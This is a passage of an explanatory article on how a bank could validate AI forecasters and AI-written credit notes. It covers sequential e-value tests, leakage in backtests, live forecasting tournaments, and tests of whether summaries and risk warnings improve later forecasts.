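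E-values let the bank look whenever it likes. They work like a bet against the system by a sceptic who starts with one dollar. In the version that Henzi and colleagues use, the sceptic chooses a probability $q$ for a claim before the outcome is known. If the system stated $p$, the sceptic's money is multiplied by

$$\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ if the claim comes true,}\qquad \frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

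If $p$ is correct, the expected multiplier is $p\cdot\frac{q}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p}=1$, so the sceptic can't expect a profit. The chance that the dollar ever grows to 20 is then at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The bank can reject the system as soon as the dollar reaches 20.

In the earlier example of 100 claims at 70%, a sceptic who believes the rate is 60% has their money multiplied by 0.857 for each true claim and by 1.333 for each false one. After 60 true and 40 false claims, the sceptic has $9.57, which is not enough to reject the system, although the ordinary test rejected it. At the same rate of success, the sceptic would reach the required $20 after about 133 claims. This test needs more claims because it allows the results to be checked at any time.

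Multiplying also assumes that each stated probability is still right given the earlier outcomes, which is not true of correlated claims in one report. The bank can instead average the multipliers within each report and multiply only across reports. If six of ten claims come true in each of the ten reports, the sceptic then ends with just $1.59, so little of the evidence remains, as with $z$.

Long horizons raise the rejection threshold further, because the bank makes new forecasts before it knows how the old ones turned out. For outcomes that arrive $k$ steps later, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives a threshold of $e\ln(k)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate. For monthly forecasts with a one-year horizon and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 135 instead of 20. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026)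 discusses an alternative that changes the e-values instead of the threshold, but it also makes the test much less likely to detect a problem.

Related methods can compare two forecasters over time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) tracks the difference in Brier scores between the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas bookmakers over 25,165 baseball games, with an interval that remains valid at every point. A bank could compare an old and a new model version in the same way.

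Researchers have also applied e-values to banks' risk models. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies a test for underestimates of expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that a firm can pass such a test by deliberately overstating its risk. Regulators may welcome that, because the firm must then hold more capital. In credit notes, overstated risk can lead healthy borrowers to lose their credit lines, so a bank should split the sceptic's dollar between bets that the system's probabilities are too low and bets that they are too high.

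### Setting pass, watch and fail in advance

The Basel zones keep a model green until enough evidence builds up against it. With text, that rule would favour systems that make few checkable claims, because a system with twenty claims can hardly fail. A pass should therefore require positive evidence. A bank could set rules like these before it sees any outcomes:

| Verdict | 95% interval for the lead over the benchmark | 95% interval for the share of "70%" claims that come true | Consequence |
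|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Entirely above zero | Entirely between 60% and 80% | Normal use |
| Watch | Any other result | Any other result | People check more notes while claims accumulate |
| Fail | Entirely below zero | Entirely outside 60–80% | Officers stop relying on the forecasts |

The system that beat the clerk on 100 borrowers has an interval from −0.009 to 0.048, so it goes on watch. The system with 60 true claims out of 100 also goes on watch, because its interval is about 42% to 78% once the bank allows for correlation within reports. Even if exactly 70% of its claims came true, that system would need about 300 claims from 30 reports to pass the calibration rule. A ten-point tolerance is a business decision, and a bank that automatically cuts credit lines at a given probability would probably want a tighter one.

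The bank should also limit the number of tests that can each fail the system. Testing five probability levels in each of four industries makes 20 tests. If they are independent and each uses the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The bank can choose one main test in advance or use a procedure such as Holm's (included in *evalci*), which sets a stricter standard when there are more tests.

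Watch will be a common verdict. With 250 independent borrowers, even the system that really beats the clerk by 0.0196 has about a 42% chance of ending its first year on watch. The bank should decide beforehand how long a system can stay on watch and which decisions it may influence in the meantime.

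## Testing AI forecasters on past events and on live questions

A bank that needs several hundred resolved claims may not want to wait years for them. It could have the AI system write notes now on loan files from June 2024, then score those notes against what the borrowers did over the following year. Banks routinely test default models this way, fitting a model on data up to 2023 and testing it on data from 2024. Because they chose the data themselves, they know that nothing from 2024 went into the model.

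An LLM's developer chose its training data, which may run to within months of the model's release and so may include reports of what happened in 2024. When information from after the forecast date reaches the system under test, researchers call it look-ahead leakage. Memorised outcomes are the most obvious kind, but not the only one.

### How later information gets into a replay

A covenant breach at a company like Northfield would probably never make the news, so an LLM is unlikely to have memorised it. But the training text would cover interest rates, consumer spending and the price of packaging, which affect how hundreds of borrowers fare. A system trained on that text could appear to forecast well for all of them. Removing Northfield's name from the file wouldn't prevent this, because the file would still show the year. The bank could tell the system to ignore everything after June 2024,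 but it couldn't check whether the system had done so.

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for most models, but the date is only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, the model answered that it had no record of a meeting. When the researchers added an instruction saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October. A developer's hidden instructions can also give a model information from after its cutoff. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

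Search tools cause more trouble, because web pages change while their stated dates stay the same. The same paper describes a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January to September 2024. One result was dated January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can also leak information about later events, even if each page is old, because today's search engine chooses which pages to show. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

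Company accounts in a database may also include later revisions. Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A bank that replays an old file with restated accounts tests the system on figures that no credit officer had at the time.

Testing only on questions that have already resolved can also give away the answer. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a forecaster on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. A bank would make the same mistake if it replayed five-year default forecasts from 2024 and kept only those it could already score, because all of those would be defaults.

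The wording of questions written from news articles can reveal the answer. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers scored above 80% on the yes-or-no questions in that set by exploiting such clues. News-based questions also leave out companies that have closed, because reporters stop writing about them. If a bank selected old files only from its current customers, it would similarly leave out many of the borrowers that defaulted.

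### Defences against leakage

The safest way to ensure that a model wasn't trained on the outcomes is to test it only on events after its release. This leaves little history to test on. By December 2026, a model released that September has only three months of it, which is enough for one quarterly covenant test but not for a one-year forecast.

A bank could replay a much longer stretch of past events with a model trained only on text up to, say, the end of 2022. If the dates on its training text were right, the model couldn't have memorised anything later. But the test would measure how well that older and probably weaker model forecasts, which may be a poor guide to how well the model the bank uses does.

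A bank can check any model for memorisation by asking it for forecasts given only the borrower's name and the date, without the loan file or search. If those forecasts are much more accurate than simply predicting the base rate, the model's training data probably included outcomes.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) applied this check and two other defences in October 2026. They posed 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from company earnings to film openings. One was whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%.

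The systems could search a frozen archive, the live web, both or neither. The archive held about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July, plus the last version of each of 684 Wikipedia articles from before that date. A page captured before the forecast date cannot contain later news, so nobody has to review it. The search ranking also used only the archive's contents.

Live web pages did need review. The search engine's date filter was set to before 1 July, but an LLM also read each page and withheld it if it contained later information or if the timing was unclear. The LLM never saw the question, so the answer couldn't influence which pages it withheld. In the runs that used only the web, it completed 302,561 reviews, counting a page each time a search returned it, and withheld 16.0% as disclosing later information. A bank that relied on the date filter alone would have let those pages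 through.

To test the reviewer, Wang and colleagues had it read 3,087 pages twice, the second time with more reasoning. It made the same decision on 95.7% of them. Only 14 pages passed the first review but failed the second. This is good evidence that the decisions are stable, though the same LLM could miss the same problems both times.

The table shows Brier scores for five of the eight models that searched, converted from the index that Wang and colleagues report:

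| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

None of the models appears to have memorised the outcomes, judging by their scores without search. The answer to 62% of the questions was yes, so a forecaster who said 62% every time would have scored 0.236. The best model scored 0.202, which is only a little better.

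The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from using both sources. The archive can't leak, so leakage doesn't explain most of the benefit of searching. All eight models did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, by an average of 0.92 points on a 100-point index, or about 0.008 in Brier score. Leakage could explain some of that lead, but the web also has company and regulators' pages that a news archive lacks, and it helped most on technology, health and culture, where such pages matter.

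Archives and screening don't protect against the flaw in the Queen Elizabeth question, and this test appears to contain it. One question, from the prediction market Polymarket, was whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September 2026. All the Polymarket questions in the set had resolved by 16 September, so this one could be there only if the answer was yes. A system could exploit this only if it knew roughly when the test was taking place, but the software that ran the GPT models gave them the date of the run.

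The benefit of searching also varied with the questions. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly worse with the archive than with no search. That run used 232 questions posed as of 1 March and allowed at most 20 searches and page reads per question instead of 100.

In *Forecast-Dojo* (September 2026), Ye, Wang and colleagues tested 12 LLMs on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026, with an archive of 18.8 million news articles. They replayed each event at several dates, as a bank would if it updated its note on Northfield every month. Many events had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier scores here run from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome equal probability scored 0.771. The best LLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.650 without research tools and 0.546 with tools and a notebook that it carried from one date to the next. The market's prices scored 0.498.

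The models improved as events unfolded. Without the notebook, their average score was 0.670 over the opening third of an event and 0.606 over the final third. The market improved much more, from 0.597 to 0.438. Its lead is more impressive because Ye and colleagues had removed events where the market was already nearly certain of the answer that proved correct, which excluded some of its best forecasts.

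Ye and colleagues' archive gives a weaker guarantee than the other one because they date an article mainly by the publication or modification date on the page, and use the capture date only if there is no other. If a publisher updated a page without changing its date, the later text could appear under the earlier date.

A replay can also supply training material. Ye and colleagues trained a small LLM on a larger one's research and forecasts about earlier events. The small model's score on later events improved from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better), a large gain but still only slightly better than giving every outcome equal probability.

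### Live tests

The forecasting site Metaculus distrusts claims that LLMs match the best human forecasters when those claims are based on tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives two reasons for this distrust. Such tests are error-prone, and many of the papers report leaks. The alternative is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Training text and web pages then can't contain the answer, although they may contain other people's forecasts.

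ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known live test. According to the research group Epoch AI, about half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from databases of economic statistics, share prices and conflicts. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best LLM, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101 according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute considered AI systems and superforecasters about even. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* names systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy it could not statistically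 distinguish from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before.

The results described as "indistinguishable" vary. In a test of whether the superforecasters are more accurate, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the other two companies' systems. The lower values are weak evidence that people still had a small lead. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on the 2026 questions. Good Judgment objects to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. It sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

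Another difficulty is that ForecastBench gives entrants the market price on market questions. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone had improved on that price by 11 August. Of the 527 forecasters tested, 442 had done worse than the price they received, so an entrant could have beaten most of them by copying it. None had done reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

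A bank could make the same mistake. If Northfield's file contains a credit rating, a system that turns the rating into a probability may look like a skilled analyst. The clerk who serves as the benchmark should therefore see the rating too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends a similar approach for public tests, giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much each system adds to it.

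Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' predictions from the AI systems, or bots, in its tournaments so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions and scored their combined forecast against that of the ten professionals. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

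| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Wilson (2026) published the newest result, from the summer tournament, on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its p-value of 0.935 implies roughly the interval in the last row, so either the professionals or the bots may still be several points better. Even the more precise spring tournament had only about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five points. The improvement since mid-2025 is much clearer than the current ranking.

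Four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts helped only when the forecasters were good. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so a bank that averages the outputs of several AI systems should first check that each is worth including.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the interim standings on 20 August, with a bot first, people second and third, and bots fourth and fifth. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

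On 19 November, Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. Most of the evidence fits "equal". But most of the leading systems are specialised products, and Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. A bank that uses a general model to write credit notes can't assume that the model would forecast as well as Cassi's system.

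Models also scored about the same as markets. On the 54 questions in Wang and colleagues' replay that had a matching Polymarket contract, six models with access to both sources scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the 100-point index. These models may have done better against the market than the ones Ye and colleagues tested because they were newer, but the two sets of questions also differ.

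### Answers in the forecaster's own words

In all these tests, someone else had listed the possible outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, from December 2025, comes closest to free text. Its questions include who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the LLM has to supply both a name and its confidence.

The researchers started with about 248,000 news articles from five outlets, published between June 2023 and April 2025. One LLM drafted the questions. Another rejected any that the article didn't clearly answer, chose the best one left, and rewrote wording that revealed the answer. Before this rewriting, over 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer outright. After removing questions with numerical answers and some older ones, the researchers had 52,183 left from about 745,000 drafts.

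To measure the effect of the cleaning, they trained the same LLM on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 uncleaned questions made it a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

Most answers were one to three words long, and about 65% were names of people or places, which made them fairly easy to mark. An LLM judge decided whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, so "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" would count as "Geoffrey Hinton". Two different judges agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found the judges right at least 95% of the time. A judge would find it harder to decide whether "refinancing pressure is building" matches what happened at Northfield.

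The researchers first trained the LLM with the Brier-based rule for an answer and a confidence, scaled so that zero confidence always scores zero. They found that this rule discouraged guessing. If the best available answer has a 5% chance of being right, an honest forecaster expects to gain only 0.05², or 0.0025, by giving it. The LLM learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence to about 40% of the questions. The researchers then added one point for each correct answer, which raises the expected gain in this example to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so reporting true confidence still gives the highest expected score. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved.

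The test of the final model used 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five other outlets. The model could use news from a frozen archive, but only articles published at least a month before each question resolved. It has 8 billion parameters and got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times as large. It also named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, though less often than some other large models.

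Much of the gain came from better-calibrated confidence rather than greater knowledge. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 training questions, the share of correct answers rose only from 19.3% to 22.4%. The average score rose from −0.009, slightly below the score for never claiming any confidence, to 0.086. The model's calibration also improved on general knowledge and science questions. Its forecasts became more consistent on most logical checks, but less so on pairs of opposites.

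An LLM trained only on yes-or-no questions barely improved on open-ended ones, and one trained only on open-ended questions didn't improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on one format did little for the other even though both are short and ask about the same kind of public events, so a bank shouldn't expect skill at either to carry over automatically to a long credit report.

### From short questions to a long report

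The researchers excluded long written forecasts because "it is unclear how to grade these". A multi-page report on Northfield would contain many short forecasts, and an AI system with a good tournament record deserves some trust on those, at least when they concern public events over a few weeks or months. The median question in Wang and colleagues' test ran for 62 days. The record is weaker evidence of how well the system would predict a covenant breach that is a year away and depends on private accounts.

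Tournaments also don't test whether a system can find the right questions, which a report writer has to do. A system could give accurate probabilities for every tournament question and still write a report that misses the main risk.

The claims in a report are also connected. Suppose an author predicts that Northfield's largest customer will leave, that sales will then fall short of the company's plan and that Northfield will breach its covenant. With an 80% chance for each event, the chance of all three would be 51% if they were independent, but it could be anywhere from 40% to 80% depending on how they are related. Separate questions about each event wouldn't show whether the author had judged that relationship correctly. Alexander lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chance of another, among the areas where AI forecasters' abilities remain to be tested.

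Wang and colleagues examined some of the failures in their test and found systems applying correct facts to the wrong case, an error that a reader would find hard to spot. One question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The systems found that a gold coin would take many months to produce and concluded that no coin would be ready. They missed a separate one-dollar coin on a faster schedule. In a long report, an error like this could affect every later page, even if each page cited accurate facts.

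In another case, forecasters across the film industry overestimated the opening weekend of Disney's *Moana*. The systems found this consensus and followed it, and treated the few dissenting forecasts as unlikely. A credit report that draws on analysts' published views could also repeat their mistakes, and its many sources would make it look well supported.

A bank can directly test part of the link between short answers and long reports by asking the system for the probability that Northfield will breach by June 2027, and separately asking a few readers what probability the system's report implies. If the system answers 20% and the readers infer 60%, the bank can't use the system's record on short questions to judge what its reports lead people to believe.

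## Summaries, risk warnings and recommendations

Much of what a bank's AI system writes has no yes-or-no outcome such as whether a covenant was breached. A summary makes no forecast of its own, a warning may lead someone to prevent the event, and a recommendation changes what happens next. A bank can still compare all three with later events, but each requires a different comparison.

### Whether a summary kept what later mattered

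A summary can pass a validator's first-day faithfulness check and still omit the most important fact. Suppose Northfield's contract with its largest customer expires in March, and this appears in a footnote on page 41 of its 60-page file. A one-page summary that accurately covers sales, debt and management is faithful even if it omits the footnote. But if the customer leaves in March and Northfield breaches its covenant, the footnote will have been the information the credit officer most needed.

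It is harder to decide whether the omission was a mistake, because the file also contains dozens of worrying details that came to nothing. Some of the best evidence on how well people recognise what will matter comes from *Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a study of 1,952,029 cables between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official documentary record of American foreign policy.

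To estimate what diplomats thought important at the time, the researchers combined 22 labels on each cable, such as its secrecy classification and whether it was for the president's or secretary of state's attention. They also trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978 to predict which ones historians would choose, using the labels, other details and the topics of the text. The test was to find the 168 chosen cables among about 322,000 from 1979.

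| | Cables picked | Picks that historians chose | Chosen cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 (2.2%) | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 141 |

Only 0.05% of random picks would have been right, so the labels did about 40 times better than chance and the model about 260 times better, but both missed more than four-fifths of the chosen cables. The task looks much easier on a balanced sample. When the researchers mixed the chosen cables from all seven years with an equal number of others, the diplomats' labels had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.05 on the full collection. A validator who tests whether a summary includes one important passage rather than one trivial passage will get a similarly inflated result.

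The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even a perfectly informed observer could not know an event's historical significance at the time, because that depends on later events. For example, the model gave the second-lowest score of all the chosen cables to one from 1979 about a review of a policy against hiring gay people. The cable looked like routine administration, but scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights.

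The historians' selection is an imperfect standard, since they often needed only one of several cables about the same event. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct picks. Counting all 83 as correct would raise the model's F1 score from 0.14 to 0.24, which is still low.

A bank therefore shouldn't penalize a summary for every omission that hindsight reveals. It can compare the summary with one of the same length that an analyst wrote from the same file. A year later, someone who has seen neither summary highlights the passages in the file that were relevant to what happened, and the bank counts how many of those passages each summary kept. The sample should include borrowers that stayed healthy, because otherwise a summary that keeps only bad news will score higher.

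The AI system could also attach a list of omitted details that an officer might want to check. Risi and colleagues suggest something similar for archives. They think a model tuned to miss less could find more than 80% of the chosen cables, though with more false alarms, and leave historians a much smaller set to read.

Share prices offer a quicker test for summaries of company disclosures. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, reported that ChatGPT's summaries explained stock market reactions better than the original documents did. Nikolaev withdrew the paper in October 2025, after a co-author's attempt to replicate key results did not support them. The paper is therefore not evidence that AI summaries keep the information investors need.

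Even a sound test of this kind would measure only what investors noticed at the time. The footnote about Northfield's customer might not move a share price until March. A summary that exaggerated a document's tone might also track prices more closely than a faithful one.

### Testing whether a text improves forecasts

A value-added test measures whether the AI system's note improves forecasts, so nobody has to decide which passages mattered. Some readers forecast the chance of a breach for a borrower such as Northfield from its basic details, others also see the note, and the bank compares the two groups' scores over many borrowers. An LLM can replace the readers. The test also covers vague sentences such as "Refinancing pressure at Northfield is building", which may still improve a forecast.

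The result depends heavily on what readers have without the text. Yu, Liu and He (2024), in *Same Company, Same Signal*, collected transcripts of 1,800 earnings calls, in which executives present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. The calls covered 90 companies over 20 quarters. The task was to predict volatility, or how much the share price would swing, over periods of 3 to 30 days after each call. These were the average errors for 2021 to 2023:

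| Basis of the prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Average volatility after the same company's earlier calls | 0.252 |
| Model using Gemini's summary of the call | 0.260 |
| Model using a random code for each company | 0.265 |
| Average volatility after all companies' earlier calls | 0.307 |
| Model using a random code for each call | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o's direct forecast from the call | 0.345 |

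The model given the summaries did only slightly better than one given the company's identity and no text. Summaries of the same company's calls closely resembled each other, so they may have helped mainly by identifying the company. However, Yu and colleagues compared the text with the company's history instead of adding it to that history, so a summary might still improve a forecast that already used past volatility. In a bank's test, the readers without the note should therefore see Northfield's past ratios and covenant record as well as its basic details.

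Readers may also forecast better with any note, even one about a different borrower, perhaps because it reminds them how rarely borrowers breach or prompts them to think longer. To separate this effect from the value of the note's content, the bank can give a third group a note about a different borrower, with the names changed. Suppose the average Brier score is 0.074 without a note, 0.068 with another borrower's note and 0.066 with the right one. The right note improves the score by 0.008, but 0.006 of that comes from having any note.

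### Predictive Credit

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li et al., 2026) used this three-way design on notes by AI research agents. In a typical case, an agent saw a machine-learning experiment and a planned change to it, such as stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise). The agent wrote a note explaining what the change should do. An LLM then forecast how much the change would improve or worsen the result, and the researchers compared this forecast with the actual result.

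The forecaster received the description alone, the description with the matched note, or the description with a swapped note from another case. The researchers calculated two gains from the average errors: the error with the description alone minus the error with the matched note, and the error with a swapped note minus the error with the matched note. A useful note should make both gains positive. A matched note could beat a swapped one merely because the swapped one misled the forecaster, so the comparison with the description alone is also necessary.

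The three studies covered 336 cases. Of these, 120 were small learning problems that the researchers designed, 72 involved predicting chemical activity in toxicity tests, and 144 used ordinary tables of data, such as house prices. The researchers fixed the forecasts before anyone saw the outcomes. None of the studies confirmed that the notes improved forecasts.

On the 144 cases, part of the problem was that the forecaster often didn't receive the notes. Software first sorted each note into a card with six fields, such as the expected size of the effect and what would prove the explanation wrong, and 78 of the cards were empty. The researchers therefore ran a replay in which the forecaster, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received all 144 notes in full. It made two forecasts per case in each of three conditions, for a total of 864.

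| The forecaster received | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0826 |
| Description and matched note | 0.0831 |
| Description and swapped note | 0.0820 |

The main analysis divided each error by the typical size of the effects in its task, so that tasks with large effects didn't dominate. Matched notes did better than swapped notes by 0.006, or less than 1% of a typical effect (95% interval −0.096 to 0.090). They did worse than the description alone, with a difference of −0.091 (−0.269 to 0.040), but both intervals include zero.

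The forecaster could use a good note. In a separate check on 40 tasks, the researchers wrote notes stating whether the underlying relationship was linear, which largely determined whether the planned change would help. The average error was 6.4 percentage points with the description, 3.8 with the true note and 8.2 with a false one. Of the 4.4-point gap between the true and false notes, 1.8 points came from the false note making the forecasts worse. The likelier explanation for the replay result is therefore that the agents' notes contained little useful information beyond the description.

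The swapped notes were hard to beat, though, because each came from a case with the same task and planned change but a different random selection of data. In three-quarters of these pairs, the change affected both cases in the same direction, so a swapped note could be nearly as informative as the right one. On the 120 designed problems, where swapped notes concerned a different change, matched notes beat them by 0.051 on one of two accuracy measures (95% interval 0.002 to 0.108). Matched notes also beat the description by 0.036, but that difference was not statistically significant.

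A bank would have the same choice of which note to swap in for the Northfield note. Using one about another packaging company with the same rating tests whether the Northfield note contains anything specific to Northfield, while using one about an airline mainly tests whether it contains anything about packaging.

The toxicity cases also show why agreement between forecasts is a poor sign of quality. Repeated forecasts from DeepSeek V4 Pro typically differed by 0.0100 with the description, 0.0036 with the matched card and 0.0041 with a swapped card. The average error barely changed, at 0.0206, 0.0204 and 0.0202 respectively. Similarly, a note can give every credit officer the same opinion of Northfield without making that opinion more accurate, and a note about the wrong company might produce almost as much agreement.

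### Warnings about rare events

Even a good system's warnings about rare events are usually false alarms. Suppose ten of a bank's 1,000 borrowers will default this year, and an AI system flags eight of them along with 50 others. Only 14% of the flagged borrowers will default, but that compares with 0.2% of the rest, so the warnings are very informative.

Whether a bank should act on risk warnings depends on the cost of reviewing them and the losses they prevent. If a review costs $5,000 and catching a default early saves $100,000, a bank that reviews 58 warnings and catches eight defaults spends $290,000 and saves $800,000. A validator who reported only that 86% of the warnings were wrong would give the bank a reason to switch off a profitable system.

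### Warnings that prevent the event

A warning can also look inaccurate because the bank acted on it. Suppose the system correctly gives each of 100 borrowers a 30% chance of default if the bank does nothing. The bank renegotiates all 100 loans, which halves the risk, and 15 borrowers default. The system's Brier score is 0.150. A rival system that stated 15% for everyone would have scored better, at 0.128, although the bank might not have renegotiated if it had seen that lower figure.

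The same effect can corrupt training data. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. An AI system trained on a bank's old files could rate borrowers with alarming accounts as safe if the bank's officers had rescued most of them.

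One remedy is to have the system forecast what will happen if the bank takes no special action, and ideally also what will happen if it does. The bank also has to record what it did and when. However, officers often leave borrowers alone because they have other reasons to trust them, so the default rate among these borrowers may be too low to test the forecast fairly.

Before launch, a bank can avoid the problem by running the system silently for several months. Nobody reads the warnings during that time, so they can't influence the events the bank later compares them with. Officers would still act on their own concerns, so the test measures risk under the bank's existing practice, not under complete inaction. Once the system is in use, the bank can reduce the problem by scoring warnings against an outcome that occurs before anyone can respond, such as Northfield's debt ratio at the next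 quarterly test.

### Narratives that list every danger

A narrative that mentions lawsuits, cyberattacks, new tariffs, a strike and the loss of a major customer will look like a good prediction if any of them happens. The remedy is to score every danger on the list, including the ones that did not occur, and to check whether the list differs between borrowers. Suppose the system warns that 90 of 100 borrowers may lose a major customer. Nine of those 90 lose one, and so does one of the other ten. The warning came before nine of the ten losses, but the loss rate is 10% in both groups, so the warning does not help identify which borrowers are more likely to lose a major customer.

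A good warning can also be easy to miss in a long list. If the system must rank the risks by importance and give a probability for the top three, the bank can compare borrowers for whom a risk ranks first with those for whom it ranks near the bottom.

### AI risk assessments of earnings calls

*From Transcripts to Insights* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) tested AI-written risk narratives against later market data on a large scale. The researchers used GPT-3.5 on 69,969 earnings calls by 4,983 companies between January 2018 and March 2023. For political, climate and AI-related risk, the model wrote a summary limited to what people said on the call and an assessment that could also draw on its general knowledge. The paper is separate from the one that Nikolaev withdrew, although the same three researchers wrote both.

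They scored each text by dividing its length by the transcript's length, so a longer text counted as greater risk. They compared this score with two measures of volatility. One was the volatility traders expected over the next 90 days, as implied by option prices at quarter-end. The other compared the share's unexplained price swings from 6 to 28 trading days after the call with those over roughly the previous year. The calculations allowed for company size, industry and date.

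Companies with longer political risk assessments had more volatile shares, but the relationship was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with an increase of 0.04 standard deviations in implied volatility and 0.06 in the other measure. By itself, the score accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in volatility, so it would be of little use for judging a single company.

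The assessments predicted volatility better than the summaries did, which suggests that the LLM's general knowledge helped. For example, on the phone company SK Telecom's 2018 call, analysts asked about selling handsets and phone contracts together, but nobody explicitly discussed regulation. GPT-3.5 identified the practice as a regulatory risk, and Japan banned such bundles in 2019. But the model's training text ran to September 2021, so it may have contained news of the ban.

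The researchers tested for this kind of leakage with calls from January 2022 onwards. The links between volatility and the political and climate risk assessments remained statistically significant. AI risk, which had shown little connection with volatility before 2022, now had an effect of 0.03 standard deviations on both measures. *Caution Ahead*, a paper from Chicago's Booth business school, is more sceptical of the wider literature and attributes much of AI models' apparent success on accounting and finance tasks to artifacts of the modelling.

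Yu and colleagues found that transcripts mostly identify the company. That is a reasonable objection here too, but it doesn't fully explain the results. One of the volatility measures compares each share with its own past, and the results for assessments held up when Kim and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between companies.

More fundamentally, the test never checked whether any statement in an assessment came true. Three paragraphs explaining why a new regulation will not hurt a company would raise its risk score. For one call, GPT-3.5 produced no climate risk summary because nobody had mentioned the subject, but its assessment still warned of high energy use, electronic waste and a large carbon footprint, which could apply to many companies. The study provides good evidence that the amount GPT-3.5 writes about risk carries some information, but little evidence about whether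 what it writes is correct.

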